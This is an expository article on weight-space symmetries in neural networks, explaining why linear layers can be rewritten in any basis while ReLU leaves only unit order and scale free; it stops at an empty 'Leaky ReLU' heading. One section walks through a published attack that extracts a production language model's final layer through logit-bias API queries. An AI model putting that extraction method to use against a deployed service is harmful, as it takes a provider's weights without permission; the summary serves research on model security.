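# Weight-space symmetries and the bases they leave undetermined in a neural network layer

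## What does it mean for a layer's basis to be left undetermined?

A weight-space symmetry of a neural network is a change to its weights that leaves the function it computes unchanged. The simplest example is swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections. Some networks also allow far more drastic changes, such as replacing every neuron in a layer with a mixture of the original ones. This matters to anyone who studies a network one neuron at a time, because the neurons they examine may be only one of many possible sets that would give the network the same function.

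### Layers, units and bases

A feedforward network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a list of biases $b$, and then applies an activation function $\sigma$ to each of the resulting numbers separately. The activation function is a fixed curve. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so that $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The last layer usually has no activation function. A network with one hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output, therefore computes

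$$f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

The hidden layer's $n$ outputs are the coordinates of a point in an $n$-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. A unit, or neuron, is one of these coordinates together with the weights attached to it. For unit $i$, these are row $i$ of $W_1$ (its incoming weights), entry $i$ of $b_1$ (its bias) and column $i$ of $W_2$ (its outgoing weights).

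A basis of activation space is a set of $n$ vectors such that every point is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The unit basis has one vector along each unit's axis, but there are infinitely many others. Changing basis means describing the same points with different coordinates, and an invertible matrix converts the old coordinates to the new ones. For example, the point $(3, 1)$ could be described by the sum and difference of its coordinates, $(4, 2)$. The matrix for this is $\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{bmatrix}$, and its inverse recovers $(3, 1)$ from $(4, 2)$. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) ask whether it is legitimate to analyse a layer in the unit basis (they call it the activation basis) when so many alternatives exist.

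### Many weight settings, one function

A reparametrization changes a network's weights and biases without changing its output on any input. The fibre of a function is the set of all weight settings, for one architecture, that compute it. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines the fibre as the function's preimage under the map from weight settings to functions.

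Godfrey and colleagues give a small case with two inputs, two ReLU units, two outputs and no biases. One network has

$$W_1 = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix},\quad W_2 = \begin{bmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},$$

and the other has

$$W_1 = \begin{bmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{bmatrix},\quad W_2 = \begin{bmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

Multiplying through shows that both return $(3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2))$. Every matrix has changed, but only because the two units swapped places. Such changes divide the set of all weight settings into classes that each represent a single function. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this division and calls the set of classes the quotient space.

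Zhao and colleagues also list two looser notions of sameness: changes that preserve a network's outputs only on particular inputs, and changes that preserve the training loss but alter the function. The strict version is the natural default, but the restriction to particular inputs matters for a ReLU unit whose input is never negative on the data at hand.

Reparametrizations that one can combine and undo form a group. A group is a collection of operations with a rule for combining any two into a single operation in the collection. One operation must do nothing, every operation must have an inverse, and the result of a chain of operations must not depend on which neighbouring pair one combines first. The reorderings of a layer's units form a group, since doing one after another gives a reordering and every reordering has an inverse. Three units have 6 reorderings and ten units have 3,628,800.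 A much larger group is $GL(n)$, which consists of all invertible $n \times n$ matrices, or equivalently all changes of basis of an $n$-dimensional space.

These definitions give a test for claims about units. Suppose two weight settings lie in the same fibre, and a hidden unit in one has no counterpart in the other. The function alone then gives no grounds for calling either set of units the real one, so a claim about those units has to rest on something else, such as how training went. If instead every setting in the fibre has the same units up to renumbering, a claim about "unit 7" in one setting also holds for its counterpart in every other, though the counterpart may have a different number.

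### The intertwiner condition

To find reparametrizations, take any invertible matrix $A$ and apply it just before the activation function, by replacing $W_1$ with $AW_1$ and $b_1$ with $Ab_1$. Where the activation function used to receive $z$, it now receives $Az$, and the next layer gets $\sigma(Az)$ in place of $\sigma(z)$. The next layer begins by multiplying by a matrix. So it can repair the change whenever there is an invertible matrix $B$ with

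$$\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

This is the intertwiner condition. When it holds, the repair takes one line:

$$W_2B^{-1}\,\sigma(AW_1x + Ab_1) + b_2 \;=\; W_2B^{-1}B\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 \;=\; f(x).$$

The incoming weights and bias absorb $A$, the outgoing weights absorb the inverse of $B$, and the two cancel in the middle.

Godfrey and colleagues prove this for a network of any depth, with a separate matrix $A_i$ and partner $B_i$ at each hidden layer (Proposition 3.4). The weights $W_i$ become $A_iW_iB_{i-1}^{-1}$, the bias $b_i$ becomes $A_ib_i$, and the cancellation repeats between each pair of neighbouring layers. The first layer has no $B_{i-1}^{-1}$, and the last has no $A_i$. In an architecture with residual connections, which carry a layer's values past some later layers and add them back in, the formula still works if the layers joined this way all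 use the same $A$.

A ReLU example from the same paper illustrates the condition. Let $A = \begin{bmatrix}0&1\\2&0\end{bmatrix}$, which sends $(z_1, z_2)$ to $(z_2, 2z_1)$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(2z_1) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$, applying $A$ before or after ReLU gives the same result, so $B = A$ works. But no $B$ works for $A = \begin{bmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$, which adds the second coordinate to the first. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -1)$ both become $(1, 0)$ after ReLU, so $B$ would have to give the same output for both, whereas applying $A$ first and then ReLU gives $(1, 0)$ for the first point and $(0, 0)$ for the second.

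$B$ can differ from $A$. For example, if the activation function squares its input, tripling the input multiplies the output by nine. Applying the condition to each basis vector shows that the only candidate for $B$ is $\sigma(A)\,\sigma(I)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\sigma$ acts on each entry, provided $\sigma(I)$ is invertible. For ReLU, $\sigma(I) = I$, so the candidate is $A$ with its negative entries set to zero.

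The matrices $A$ that satisfy the condition form a group, which Godfrey and colleagues call the intertwiner group of the activation function. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ satisfy it with corresponding matrices $B_1$ and $B_2$, then $\sigma(A_1A_2z) = B_1\sigma(A_2z) = B_1B_2\,\sigma(z)$, so their product satisfies it too. Substituting $A^{-1}z$ for $z$ shows that inverses also satisfy it.

The reparametrization changes the hidden activations but not the network's function. The layer's output is now $B$ times what it was, so unit 1 may take quite different values in the two versions on the same images.

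As a sanity test, Godfrey and colleagues also took a small image classifier that was about 87% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and applied a matrix $A$ to the weights and biases of one layer. They then froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The network lost significantly less accuracy when $A$ was a random member of the ReLU intertwiner group than when it was a random rotation. The proposition predicts this result, because a single change to the next weight matrix can completely undo the effect of a member of the group but not that of a random rotation.

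### How the size of the group bears on the basis

The larger the intertwiner group, the less the function determines the basis. If the group contains only reorderings, the axes are fixed and only their order is undetermined. ReLU also allows positive rescaling of each unit, which changes the scale along each axis but not its direction. For a purely linear layer, the group is all of $GL(n)$, so any basis works equally well.

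How much of a layer's basis is left undetermined therefore depends heavily on the activation function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) classifies common activation functions by the algebraic properties that decide which symmetries can arise. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that individual neurons are an artefact of the symmetry the designer chose when picking the activation function, rather than an inherent part of a vector space. This seems right mathematically, because a bare vector space has no preferred axes, and applying a function like ReLU to each coordinate separately introduces them.

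A large intertwiner group proves that the basis is undetermined, because every member of the group gives a reparametrization whatever the weights are. But a small group doesn't prove that the basis is determined. The condition that defines the group involves only the activation function, and coincidences in particular weights may allow further freedom. To show that a function fixes its units, one has to show that its fibre contains nothing beyond what the group provides.

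### A running example

A very small network is enough to show most of these effects by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden units, one output and no biases, with

$$W_1 = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{bmatrix}1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Unit 1 applies the activation function $\sigma$ to the first input, unit 2 applies it to the second, and the output is their sum, $f(x) = \sigma(x_1) + \sigma(x_2)$. With no activation function, this is $x_1 + x_2$, so the input $(3, -2)$ gives 1. With ReLU, the same input gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-2) = 3$. Both versions have the same weights, so any difference in how fully the function determines the two units comes from the activation function.

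### Fixed by the function, picked by training, or interpretable

Whether the function fixes a basis is a mathematical question about fibres, which data about training cannot answer. Whether training tends to end up in one basis rather than another is an empirical question about optimizers. Whether the units in that basis correspond to anything a person would recognise is a separate empirical question. Units that the function does not fix can therefore still be meaningful, and units that are special may not be understandable.

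The term "privileged basis" tends to blur them, because it means a basis that either the architecture or training singles out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found a case where training singles out a basis but the architecture does not. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the residual stream is the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Layers read and write through unrestricted matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream, compensate in the matrices, and have the same function. On that reasoning, the coordinates should not be special, and a large feature should be spread thinly over many of them.

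In a trained model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in the residual stream, Elhage and colleagues found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that reached extreme values. They also measured kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are, which should be 3 if the basis is arbitrary. It was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they measured the same activations in a randomly rotated basis. The normalization step does depend slightly on the basis, so they trained a version with a modified normalization that works identically in any rotated basis, and saw the same heavy tails. Rotating that model's weights barely changed the loss. Training had therefore produced a distinctive basis even though the model's function did not depend on it. They suspect, but do not claim to have shown, that the cause is Adam, a widely used optimizer that scales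 the update to each weight separately and so depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduces the extreme coordinates in a model with only 12 million parameters and attributes them to Adam.

A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that a layer's units are interpretable. Some neurons match one clean feature of the input, such as the many early neurons in the image model InceptionV1 that respond to curves, but others don't. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) hypothesises that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with units, while superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, pushes them out of line. If that is right, the function a network computes could completely determine its units, and each unit could still respond to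 many unrelated things.

There is some evidence that the activation function matters for this too. Godfrey and colleagues counted how many units in an image classifier matched a human concept, then rotated the basis and counted again. When a ReLU acted on the layer's output, the count fell as the basis turned away from the units. In two models without ReLU, the count did not fall, and in one of them it rose. This fits the idea that ReLU makes the unit basis special, but the models without ReLU also had far fewer matching units to begin with, so their counts could not have fallen as far.

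## Why can a purely linear layer be rewritten in any basis?

If a hidden layer has no activation function, the intertwiner condition $\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z)$ reduces to $Az = Bz$, and every invertible matrix $A$ satisfies it with $B = A$. One can therefore pick any $M$ in $GL(n)$, replace $W_1$ with $MW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2M^{-1}$, and get the same product:

$$(W_2M^{-1})(MW_1) = W_2W_1.$$

As before, the bias $b_1$ becomes $Mb_1$.

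An $n \times n$ matrix has $n^2$ entries, and almost every choice of them gives an invertible matrix, so the possible choices of $M$ form a family of $n^2$ dimensions. For a layer of 1,000 units, $M$ has a million entries that can vary freely. A ReLU layer of the same width has 1,000 scale factors to vary, plus the reorderings of its units. Different choices of $M$ always give different weights if $W_1$ or $W_2$ has rank $n$, where the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. If both have lower rank, some choices of $M$ other than the identity leave both matrices unchanged.

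In a deeper linear network, each hidden layer has its own $M$. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, also consider changes of basis at the input and output. These generally change the function, because they change the coordinates of what it takes in or returns.

### The running example with no activation

Without an activation function, the running example has hidden values $(x_1, x_2)$ and output $x_1 + x_2$. Now take

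$$M = \begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad M^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{bmatrix}.$$

The hidden values become $(2x_1 + x_2,\ x_1 + x_2)$, and the outgoing weights become $\begin{bmatrix}1&1\end{bmatrix}M^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix}0&1\end{bmatrix}$. For the input $(3, -2)$, the new hidden values are 4 and 1, and the output is $0 \cdot 4 + 1 \cdot 1 = 1$, as in the original network.

Unit 1 used to perform half the computation, but unit 2 now performs all of it. Unit 1's outgoing weight is zero, so switching it off would not change the output, whereas in the original network it would remove $x_1$ from the output.

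Other choices of $M$ also work. Since $W_1$ is the identity, the new incoming weights are the rows of $M$, which can be any two vectors as long as neither is a multiple of the other. Unit 1 can therefore compute any nonzero linear combination of the inputs. For example, $M = \begin{bmatrix}1000&0\\1&1\end{bmatrix}$ gives hidden values $(1000x_1,\ x_1 + x_2)$ and the same outgoing weights as before, $\begin{bmatrix}0&1\end{bmatrix}$. Unit 1 now usually has by far the largest activation in the layer but still contributes nothing to the output.

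### What every change of basis preserves

Whatever $M$ one chooses, the following stay the same:

- the product $W_2W_1$, which is $\begin{bmatrix}1&1\end{bmatrix}$ in the running example;
- the rank of the product, which is 1;
- the subspace of inputs that the product ignores (its null space), which consists of all inputs of the form $(t, -t)$;
- the subspace of outputs that the product can reach (its column space), which here is the whole number line.

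The product determines everything else on this list, so two networks with the same product agree on all of it.

Some facts about the hidden layer as a whole also remain true after the change of basis. In the original network, the value of unit 1 is $x_1$. After the change to $(2x_1 + x_2,\ x_1 + x_2)$, subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 still gives $x_1$. In general, any quantity that is a weighted sum of the old hidden values is also a weighted sum of the new ones. So $x_1$ can be read linearly from the layer for every $M$, but unit 1 represents $x_1$ only for some.

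The rewrite does not preserve lengths or angles in activation space. The inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ produce perpendicular hidden vectors in the original network, but in the rewritten one they produce $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, which are only about 18 degrees apart. Anyone who used the angle between hidden vectors to measure how similarly the network represents two inputs would therefore reach quite different conclusions from the two versions.

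### Singular vectors don't pick out units

There is one natural candidate for a special basis. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum

$$W_2W_1 = \sum_j s_j\,u_jv_j^\top.$$

The $v_j$ are perpendicular unit vectors in input space, the $u_j$ are perpendicular unit vectors in output space, and the positive numbers $s_j$ are the singular values. The product sends each $v_j$ to $u_j$ scaled by $s_j$. If the singular values are all different, these vectors are unique except for their signs.

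But "perpendicular" and "length 1" depend on how we measure lengths and angles among the inputs and outputs. In the running example, the only singular direction in input space points along $(1, 1)$. Suppose $x_1$ is a distance in metres and we record it in half-metres instead. Its value doubles, so the product becomes $\begin{bmatrix}\tfrac12&1\end{bmatrix}$, and its singular direction is $(\tfrac12, 1)$ in the new coordinates. That is $(\tfrac14, 1)$ in the old coordinates, which is a different direction from $(1, 1)$. The inputs that the product maps to zero are the same in either unit.

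Even if the inputs and outputs have an agreed measure of length, the singular vectors live in input space and output space, and nothing ties them to particular hidden units. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, show how to build a pair of weight matrices from the decomposition:

$$W_1 = \sum_j \sqrt{s_j}\;e_jv_j^\top, \qquad W_2 = \sum_j \sqrt{s_j}\;u_je_j^\top.$$

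Here the $e_j$ are directions in activation space, and any perpendicular directions of length 1 will do. If they lie along the unit axes, each unit handles one singular direction. In the running example that gives

$$W_1 \approx \begin{bmatrix}0.84&0.84\\0&0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_2 \approx \begin{bmatrix}1.19&0\end{bmatrix},$$

so that unit 1 does everything. If $e_1$ points halfway between the two axes instead, all four incoming weights are about 0.59, both outgoing weights are about 0.84, and the units are exact copies of each other. The squared weights add up to the same total in both cases, so a training penalty on squared weights, which narrows $GL(n)$ to the rotations and reflections in $O(n)$, would not favour either one.

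### When the layer is wider than it needs to be

A linear layer needs at least as many units as the rank of the product. If it has exactly that many, some element of $GL(n)$ relates any two pairs of weight matrices in the fibre. Furman and colleagues prove this as part of a more general result, that some $M$ in $GL(n)$ connects any two minimal factorizations of the same product. A factorization is minimal if $W_1$, $W_2$ and the product all have the same rank.

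The proof constructs $M$. In a minimal factorization, $W_2$ never sends two reachable hidden points to the same output. Each reachable output therefore comes from exactly one reachable hidden point in each network, and $M$ sends the first network's point to the second's. On the directions that the first network's $W_2$ maps to zero, $M$ can be any invertible map onto the directions that the second network's $W_2$ maps to zero. When the width equals the rank, every factorization is minimal and there are no such directions, so exactly one $M$ connects the two networks.

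The running example has two units but a product of rank 1, so it has one unit more than it needs. This allows weight settings that no $M$ can produce from the original, such as

$$W_1 = \begin{bmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

Unit 1 now computes $x_1 + x_2$ and unit 2 is always zero. An invertible $M$ can't turn the identity matrix into this $W_1$, because invertible matrices preserve rank. The hidden layer contains only the sum, so no readout can recover $x_1$. A change of basis can't remove $x_1$ from a layer, but two networks that compute the same function can differ in whether the layer contains it. When a layer has spare units, the network's function doesn't determine how the layer arranges its information or whether it keeps information that the output never uses.

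The changes of basis can still come as close as one likes to such a setting. Let

$$M_t = \tfrac12\begin{bmatrix}1+t&1-t\\1-t&1+t\end{bmatrix},$$

which is invertible unless $t = 0$. Each column adds up to 1, so the outgoing weights stay at $\begin{bmatrix}1&1\end{bmatrix}$ throughout. At $t = 1$ the network is the original. As $t$ shrinks, the two units grow more alike, and at $t = 0$ each computes $\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2)$. $M_0$ is not invertible, but using it as $W_1$ still gives the right output. Furman and colleagues prove that this happens in general: starting from any factorization, changes of basis can approach every minimal factorization of the same product.

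When $t$ reaches −1, the two units have swapped places, so one can exchange them gradually without ever changing this network's function. This is impossible in a linear layer with no spare units, because the swap has determinant −1 and the identity has determinant 1. Any continuous path between them must pass through determinant zero, where $M$ is not invertible. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (2019) shows that for linear networks of any depth, the fibre has $2^b$ connected components, where $b$ is the number of hidden layers whose width equals the rank of the product.

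### Stealing the last layer of a language model

Nonlinear language models still contain matrices that are multiplied together with no nonlinearity between them. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions in a text, uses the query and key matrices only through their product $W^Q(W^K)^\top$. Zhao and colleagues point out that any invertible change to one of these matrices can be canceled by a matching change to the other. The value and output matrices form the same kind of product.

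The last layer of a language model shows what this freedom means for someone trying to recover weights from behaviour. The model turns a prompt into a final hidden vector with $h$ entries, then multiplies it by a projection matrix $W$ to get a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. These scores determine the probability that each token comes next. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, set out to recover $W$ for commercial OpenAI models using only the public interface.

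The interface returned only the log-probabilities of the top five tokens, but it let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. By pushing a few tokens at a time into the top five, Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the full list of scores for a prompt, apart from a constant added to all of them. They did this for more than $h$ random prompts and put the results in the columns of a matrix $Q$. Then $Q = WH$, where the columns of $H$ are the hidden vectors, which they never saw.

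The vocabulary is much larger than $h$, so all the columns of $Q$ lie in a subspace of only $h$ dimensions, and counting the sizeable singular values of $Q$ gives $h$. The decomposition $Q = U\Sigma V^\top$ then gives

$$U\Sigma = W(HV) = WG,$$

where $G$ is an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. The attack recovers $WG$ and leaves $G$ unknown.

The attack worked on two models, ada and babbage. It found that their hidden vectors have 1,024 and 2,048 entries, which OpenAI confirmed, and extracting the matrices cost about \$4 and \$12. To check the result against the true weights, Carlini and colleagues first had to find the $G$ that best aligned the two, which left an error below $7 \times 10^{-4}$. For versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the size of the hidden vector and chose not to extract the matrix. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make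 it more expensive.

The attack recovered the rank and the subspace of reachable scores, which closely match the list of things that every $M$ preserves. It didn't recover column 7 of $W$, which would show which tokens the seventh hidden coordinate promotes. A test on the open model GPT-2 Small shows that the attack measures rank, not width. The model has 768 hidden coordinates, but the attack reported 757 because the hidden vectors spanned only 757 directions at the model's default precision. At higher precision all 768 directions appeared, though the last dozen or so were tiny.

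However, the model's behaviour leaves fewer numbers undetermined than the unknown matrix $G$ contains. Nearly all language models normalize the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer. A general change of basis would disturb this step, but a rotation preserves lengths, so the whole residual stream can still be rotated without changing the model's output. Carlini and colleagues prove that an attacker can't rule out such a rotation, although LayerNorm, a common type of normalization, slightly limits which rotations are possible. For ada, this leaves about 520,000 unknown numbers, compared with about 1,050,000 for an arbitrary $G$.

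The two figures differ because of the amount of computation required. Vectors of fixed length lie on a sphere, and multiplying by $W$ turns the sphere into an ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid to the observed scores gives $W$ up to a rotation, which would also reveal the angles between different tokens' rows of $W$. Carlini and colleagues did this for a model with 14 million parameters, but the time needed grows as $h^6$. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) presents a more reliable fitting method, which accurately recovered the ellipsoid for a model with $h = 64$. The researchers still consider it infeasible for production models. By the $h^6$ estimate, a model with ada's $h$ of 1,024 would take about 17 million times as much work as one with $h = 64$.

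Some uses of a hidden vector don't require its original basis. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that one can recover the hidden vector from the output probabilities, up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix, and uses the recovered vector to compress the probabilities without losing information. The compressed version works equally well in any basis.

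Companies often store weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits each, and Carlini and colleagues suggest using this rounding to recover $W$ itself. They argue that only one of the infinitely many candidates $WG$ would consist of properly rounded numbers, though finding it is computationally hard in general. The uniqueness claim seems too strong. Reordering the columns of $W$ would normally give another matrix of properly rounded numbers, so at best rounding would determine the axes but not their order.

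They saw no obvious way to extend the attack below the last layer, because the layers there are nonlinear. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that the obstacle is a lack of information rather than a missing technique. In a small artificial model, Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix without affecting any output. The model was designed so that its inputs filled only 8 of 64 dimensions, which meant seven-eighths of the matrix acted on directions that no input used. If the inputs had filled all 64 dimensions, this particular freedom would have disappeared.

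## Why does ReLU leave only the order and scale of units free?

Putting ReLU back between the two weight matrices removes almost all of a linear layer's freedom. The only matrices that still satisfy the intertwiner condition are those that reorder the units and multiply each by a positive factor. This is because ReLU bends at zero, and a change of basis generally moves the bends to places where the next layer can't undo the change.

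### Reordering and positive rescaling

ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so reordering a list of numbers before applying it has the same effect as reordering them afterwards. In the running example, swapping the two units gives

$$W_1 = \begin{bmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{bmatrix}1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The input $(3, -2)$ now produces the hidden values $(0, 3)$ instead of $(3, 0)$, and the output is still 3.

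Rescaling works because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ whenever $c$ is positive, a property called positive homogeneity. For example, one can multiply unit 1's incoming weights by 5 and divide its outgoing weight by 5:

$$W_1 = \begin{bmatrix}5&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{bmatrix}\tfrac15&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The same input gives hidden values $(15, 0)$ and output $\tfrac15 \cdot 15 + 0 = 3$. Any bias must be multiplied by the same factor as the incoming weights. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(5x_1 - 5)$ both become active at $x_1 = 1$, but $\mathrm{ReLU}(5x_1 - 1)$ becomes active at $x_1 = 0.2$, and no outgoing weight can change that.

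We cannot multiply a unit's incoming weights by a negative factor and compensate by changing the outgoing weights. If we multiply unit 1's incoming weights by $-1$, it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$, which is zero for every positive $x_1$. At $(3, -2)$ both hidden values are then zero, so the output is zero whatever the outgoing weights are.

Combining the two allowed operations gives a matrix with exactly one positive entry in each row and column, and zeros elsewhere. This matrix has the form $PD$, where $P$ reorders the coordinates and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of positive factors. Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024) show in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* that any sequence of reorderings and rescalings reduces to one rescaling followed by one reordering.

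### Why no other matrix works

Suppose that two invertible matrices satisfy $\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax) = B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for every $x$. Let $a_i$ be row $i$ of $A$, and let $b_{ij}$ be the entries of $B$. Entry $i$ of the equation is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i \cdot x) = \sum_j b_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j).$$

Both sides consist of linear pieces that meet along creases, which are the kinks of ReLU seen in more than one dimension. The left side has one crease, along the hyperplane $a_i \cdot x = 0$ (a line if there are two units, a plane if there are three). It is zero on one side of this hyperplane and rises on the other. The right side can bend only where some coordinate $x_j$ is zero. The rest of the proof compares the creases:

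1. Since $A$ is invertible, $a_i$ is not all zeros, and the left side really does have a crease.
2. If $a_i$ had two or more nonzero entries, its hyperplane would contain points where no coordinate is zero. Near such a point the left side would bend and the right side would not. So $a_i$ has exactly one nonzero entry. Call it $c$, and suppose it is in column $j$.
3. Let $e_j$ be the vector with 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and set $x = -e_j$. The right side is zero, because ReLU sends every coordinate of $x$ to zero. The left side is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-c)$, so $c$ can't be negative.
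4. Two rows can't have their nonzero entries in the same column, because one would be a multiple of the other and $A$ would not be invertible.

So $A$ has one positive entry in each row and column, which means it reorders the units and rescales them by positive factors. Setting $x$ to each $e_j$ in turn then shows that $B = A$.

Bökman and Kahl (2023) give another proof, which needs no geometry, in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*. They first use $-e_k$ to rule out negative entries and $e_k$ to show that $A = B$. If a row had positive entries $p$ and $q$ in two columns, then setting the first of those coordinates to $q$, the second to $-p$ and the rest to zero would make the row's left side $\mathrm{ReLU}(pq - qp) = 0$. Its right side would be $pq$, which is positive. *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation* (2025) assumes from the start that $A = B$, which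 allows a simpler test point, $e_j - e_k$.

*Statistical Characteristics of Deep Representations* (2018) includes a proof of the result, and *Equivariant Polynomial Functional Networks* (2024) describes it as well known.

### The running example with ReLU

The matrix $M = \begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}$ left the linear version of the running example unchanged. Its first row has two nonzero entries, so the proof rules it out for ReLU. As before, the rewritten network has $W_1 = M$ and $W_2 = \begin{bmatrix}0&1\end{bmatrix}$. At $x = (1, -1)$ the original network gives

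$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 1.$$

In the rewritten network, the values before ReLU are $Mx = (1, 0)$. ReLU leaves them unchanged, so the output is $0 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0 = 0$.

The rewritten network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, whereas the original computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. The two agree when neither input is negative or neither is positive, and disagree whenever the inputs have opposite signs. The original function has creases along the two axes, while the rewritten one has one crease along the diagonal $x_1 + x_2 = 0$.

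Changing the outgoing weights can't make the rewritten network match the original. The rewritten network produces the hidden values $(0, 0)$ for both inputs $(0, 0)$ and $(1, -2)$, so it must give them the same output, while the original gives 0 for one and 1 for the other. Without ReLU, the two inputs would have different hidden values, because $M$ is invertible and so never maps two different points to the same point.

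### Recovering the axes from the group

The set of matrices that ReLU allows is enough to determine the unit axes, which is part of Theorem 3.3 of Godfrey and colleagues. The theorem concerns the $n$ positive coordinate rays. Ray $j$ consists of all the points $te_j$ with $t \ge 0$, so unit $j$ takes any non-negative value on it and every other unit is zero.

The first part of the theorem is that the ReLU group consists of exactly the invertible matrices that map the set of positive coordinate rays to itself. A positive rescaling moves points along each ray, and a reordering permutes the rays, so both preserve the set. Conversely, if an invertible matrix maps every positive coordinate ray to a positive coordinate ray, each of its columns is a positive multiple of some $e_i$. No two columns are multiples of the same $e_i$, because the matrix is invertible, so it is a reordering combined with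 a positive rescaling.

The second part recovers the rays from the group. Suppose we don't know the axes and look for a finite set of rays that every matrix in the group maps to itself. The ray through $(1, 1)$ can't belong to such a set, because rescaling unit 1 by $t$ moves it to the ray through $(t, 1)$, which is different for each value of $t$. The same happens to any ray with two or more nonzero coordinates, so only the coordinate rays remain.

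This determines the axes but not which direction along each axis is positive, because the group also maps the negative coordinate rays to one another. ReLU itself distinguishes the two directions, since it leaves $e_j$ unchanged and sends $-e_j$ to zero.

The group must include rescaling to single out the coordinate rays. If it contained only reorderings, it would be finite and could move each ray to only finitely many places, so every ray would belong to some finite set that the group preserves. $GL(n)$ doesn't single out the coordinate rays either, because with two or more units it can move any ray to any other and so preserves no finite set of rays.

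Godfrey and colleagues call the theorem elementary and offer it only as a potential justification for studying individual activations.

The restriction to reordering and rescaling can also show up in trained networks. If mirroring an image has a linear effect on a layer's values both before and after ReLU, then by the proof above it can only reorder and rescale the coordinates. Bökman and Kahl trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a penalty for giving different outputs on an image and its mirror image. In the first layer, nearly every filter (the small pattern of weights that a convolutional unit applies across the image) was either symmetric or had a mirrored twin. The twins matched less closely in a network trained on both ordinary and mirrored images without the penalty. A network need not show this pattern, because its output can be unaffected by mirroring even if its individual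 layers don't respond this way.

### How much smaller the group is

Godfrey and colleagues describe the ReLU group as having $n!$ separate pieces, one for each ordering of the units. Each piece has $n$ dimensions, one for each unit's scale factor. For three units, the group has 6 pieces of 3 dimensions each, while $GL(3)$ has 9 dimensions.

Although $n!$ grows very fast, it doesn't make up for the missing dimensions. Suppose every matrix entry could take 65,536 values, half of them positive. For a layer of 1,000 units, the number of matrices in the ReLU group would have about 7,000 digits, while the number of all matrices of that size would have about 4.8 million. Using this kind of count, Godfrey and colleagues estimate that even the rank-1 matrices outnumber the ReLU group, as long as each entry can take many more values than there are units.

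The pieces are also disconnected. In the linear running example, the matrices $M_t$ exchanged the two units gradually without changing the output. With ReLU, the function changes as soon as the mixing starts. At $t = \tfrac12$ the incoming weights are $\begin{bmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&0.75\end{bmatrix}$, and the input $(1, -1)$ gives 0.5 instead of 1. Completing the swap restores the function, but no path inside the group leads to the swap.

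### Leaky ReLU

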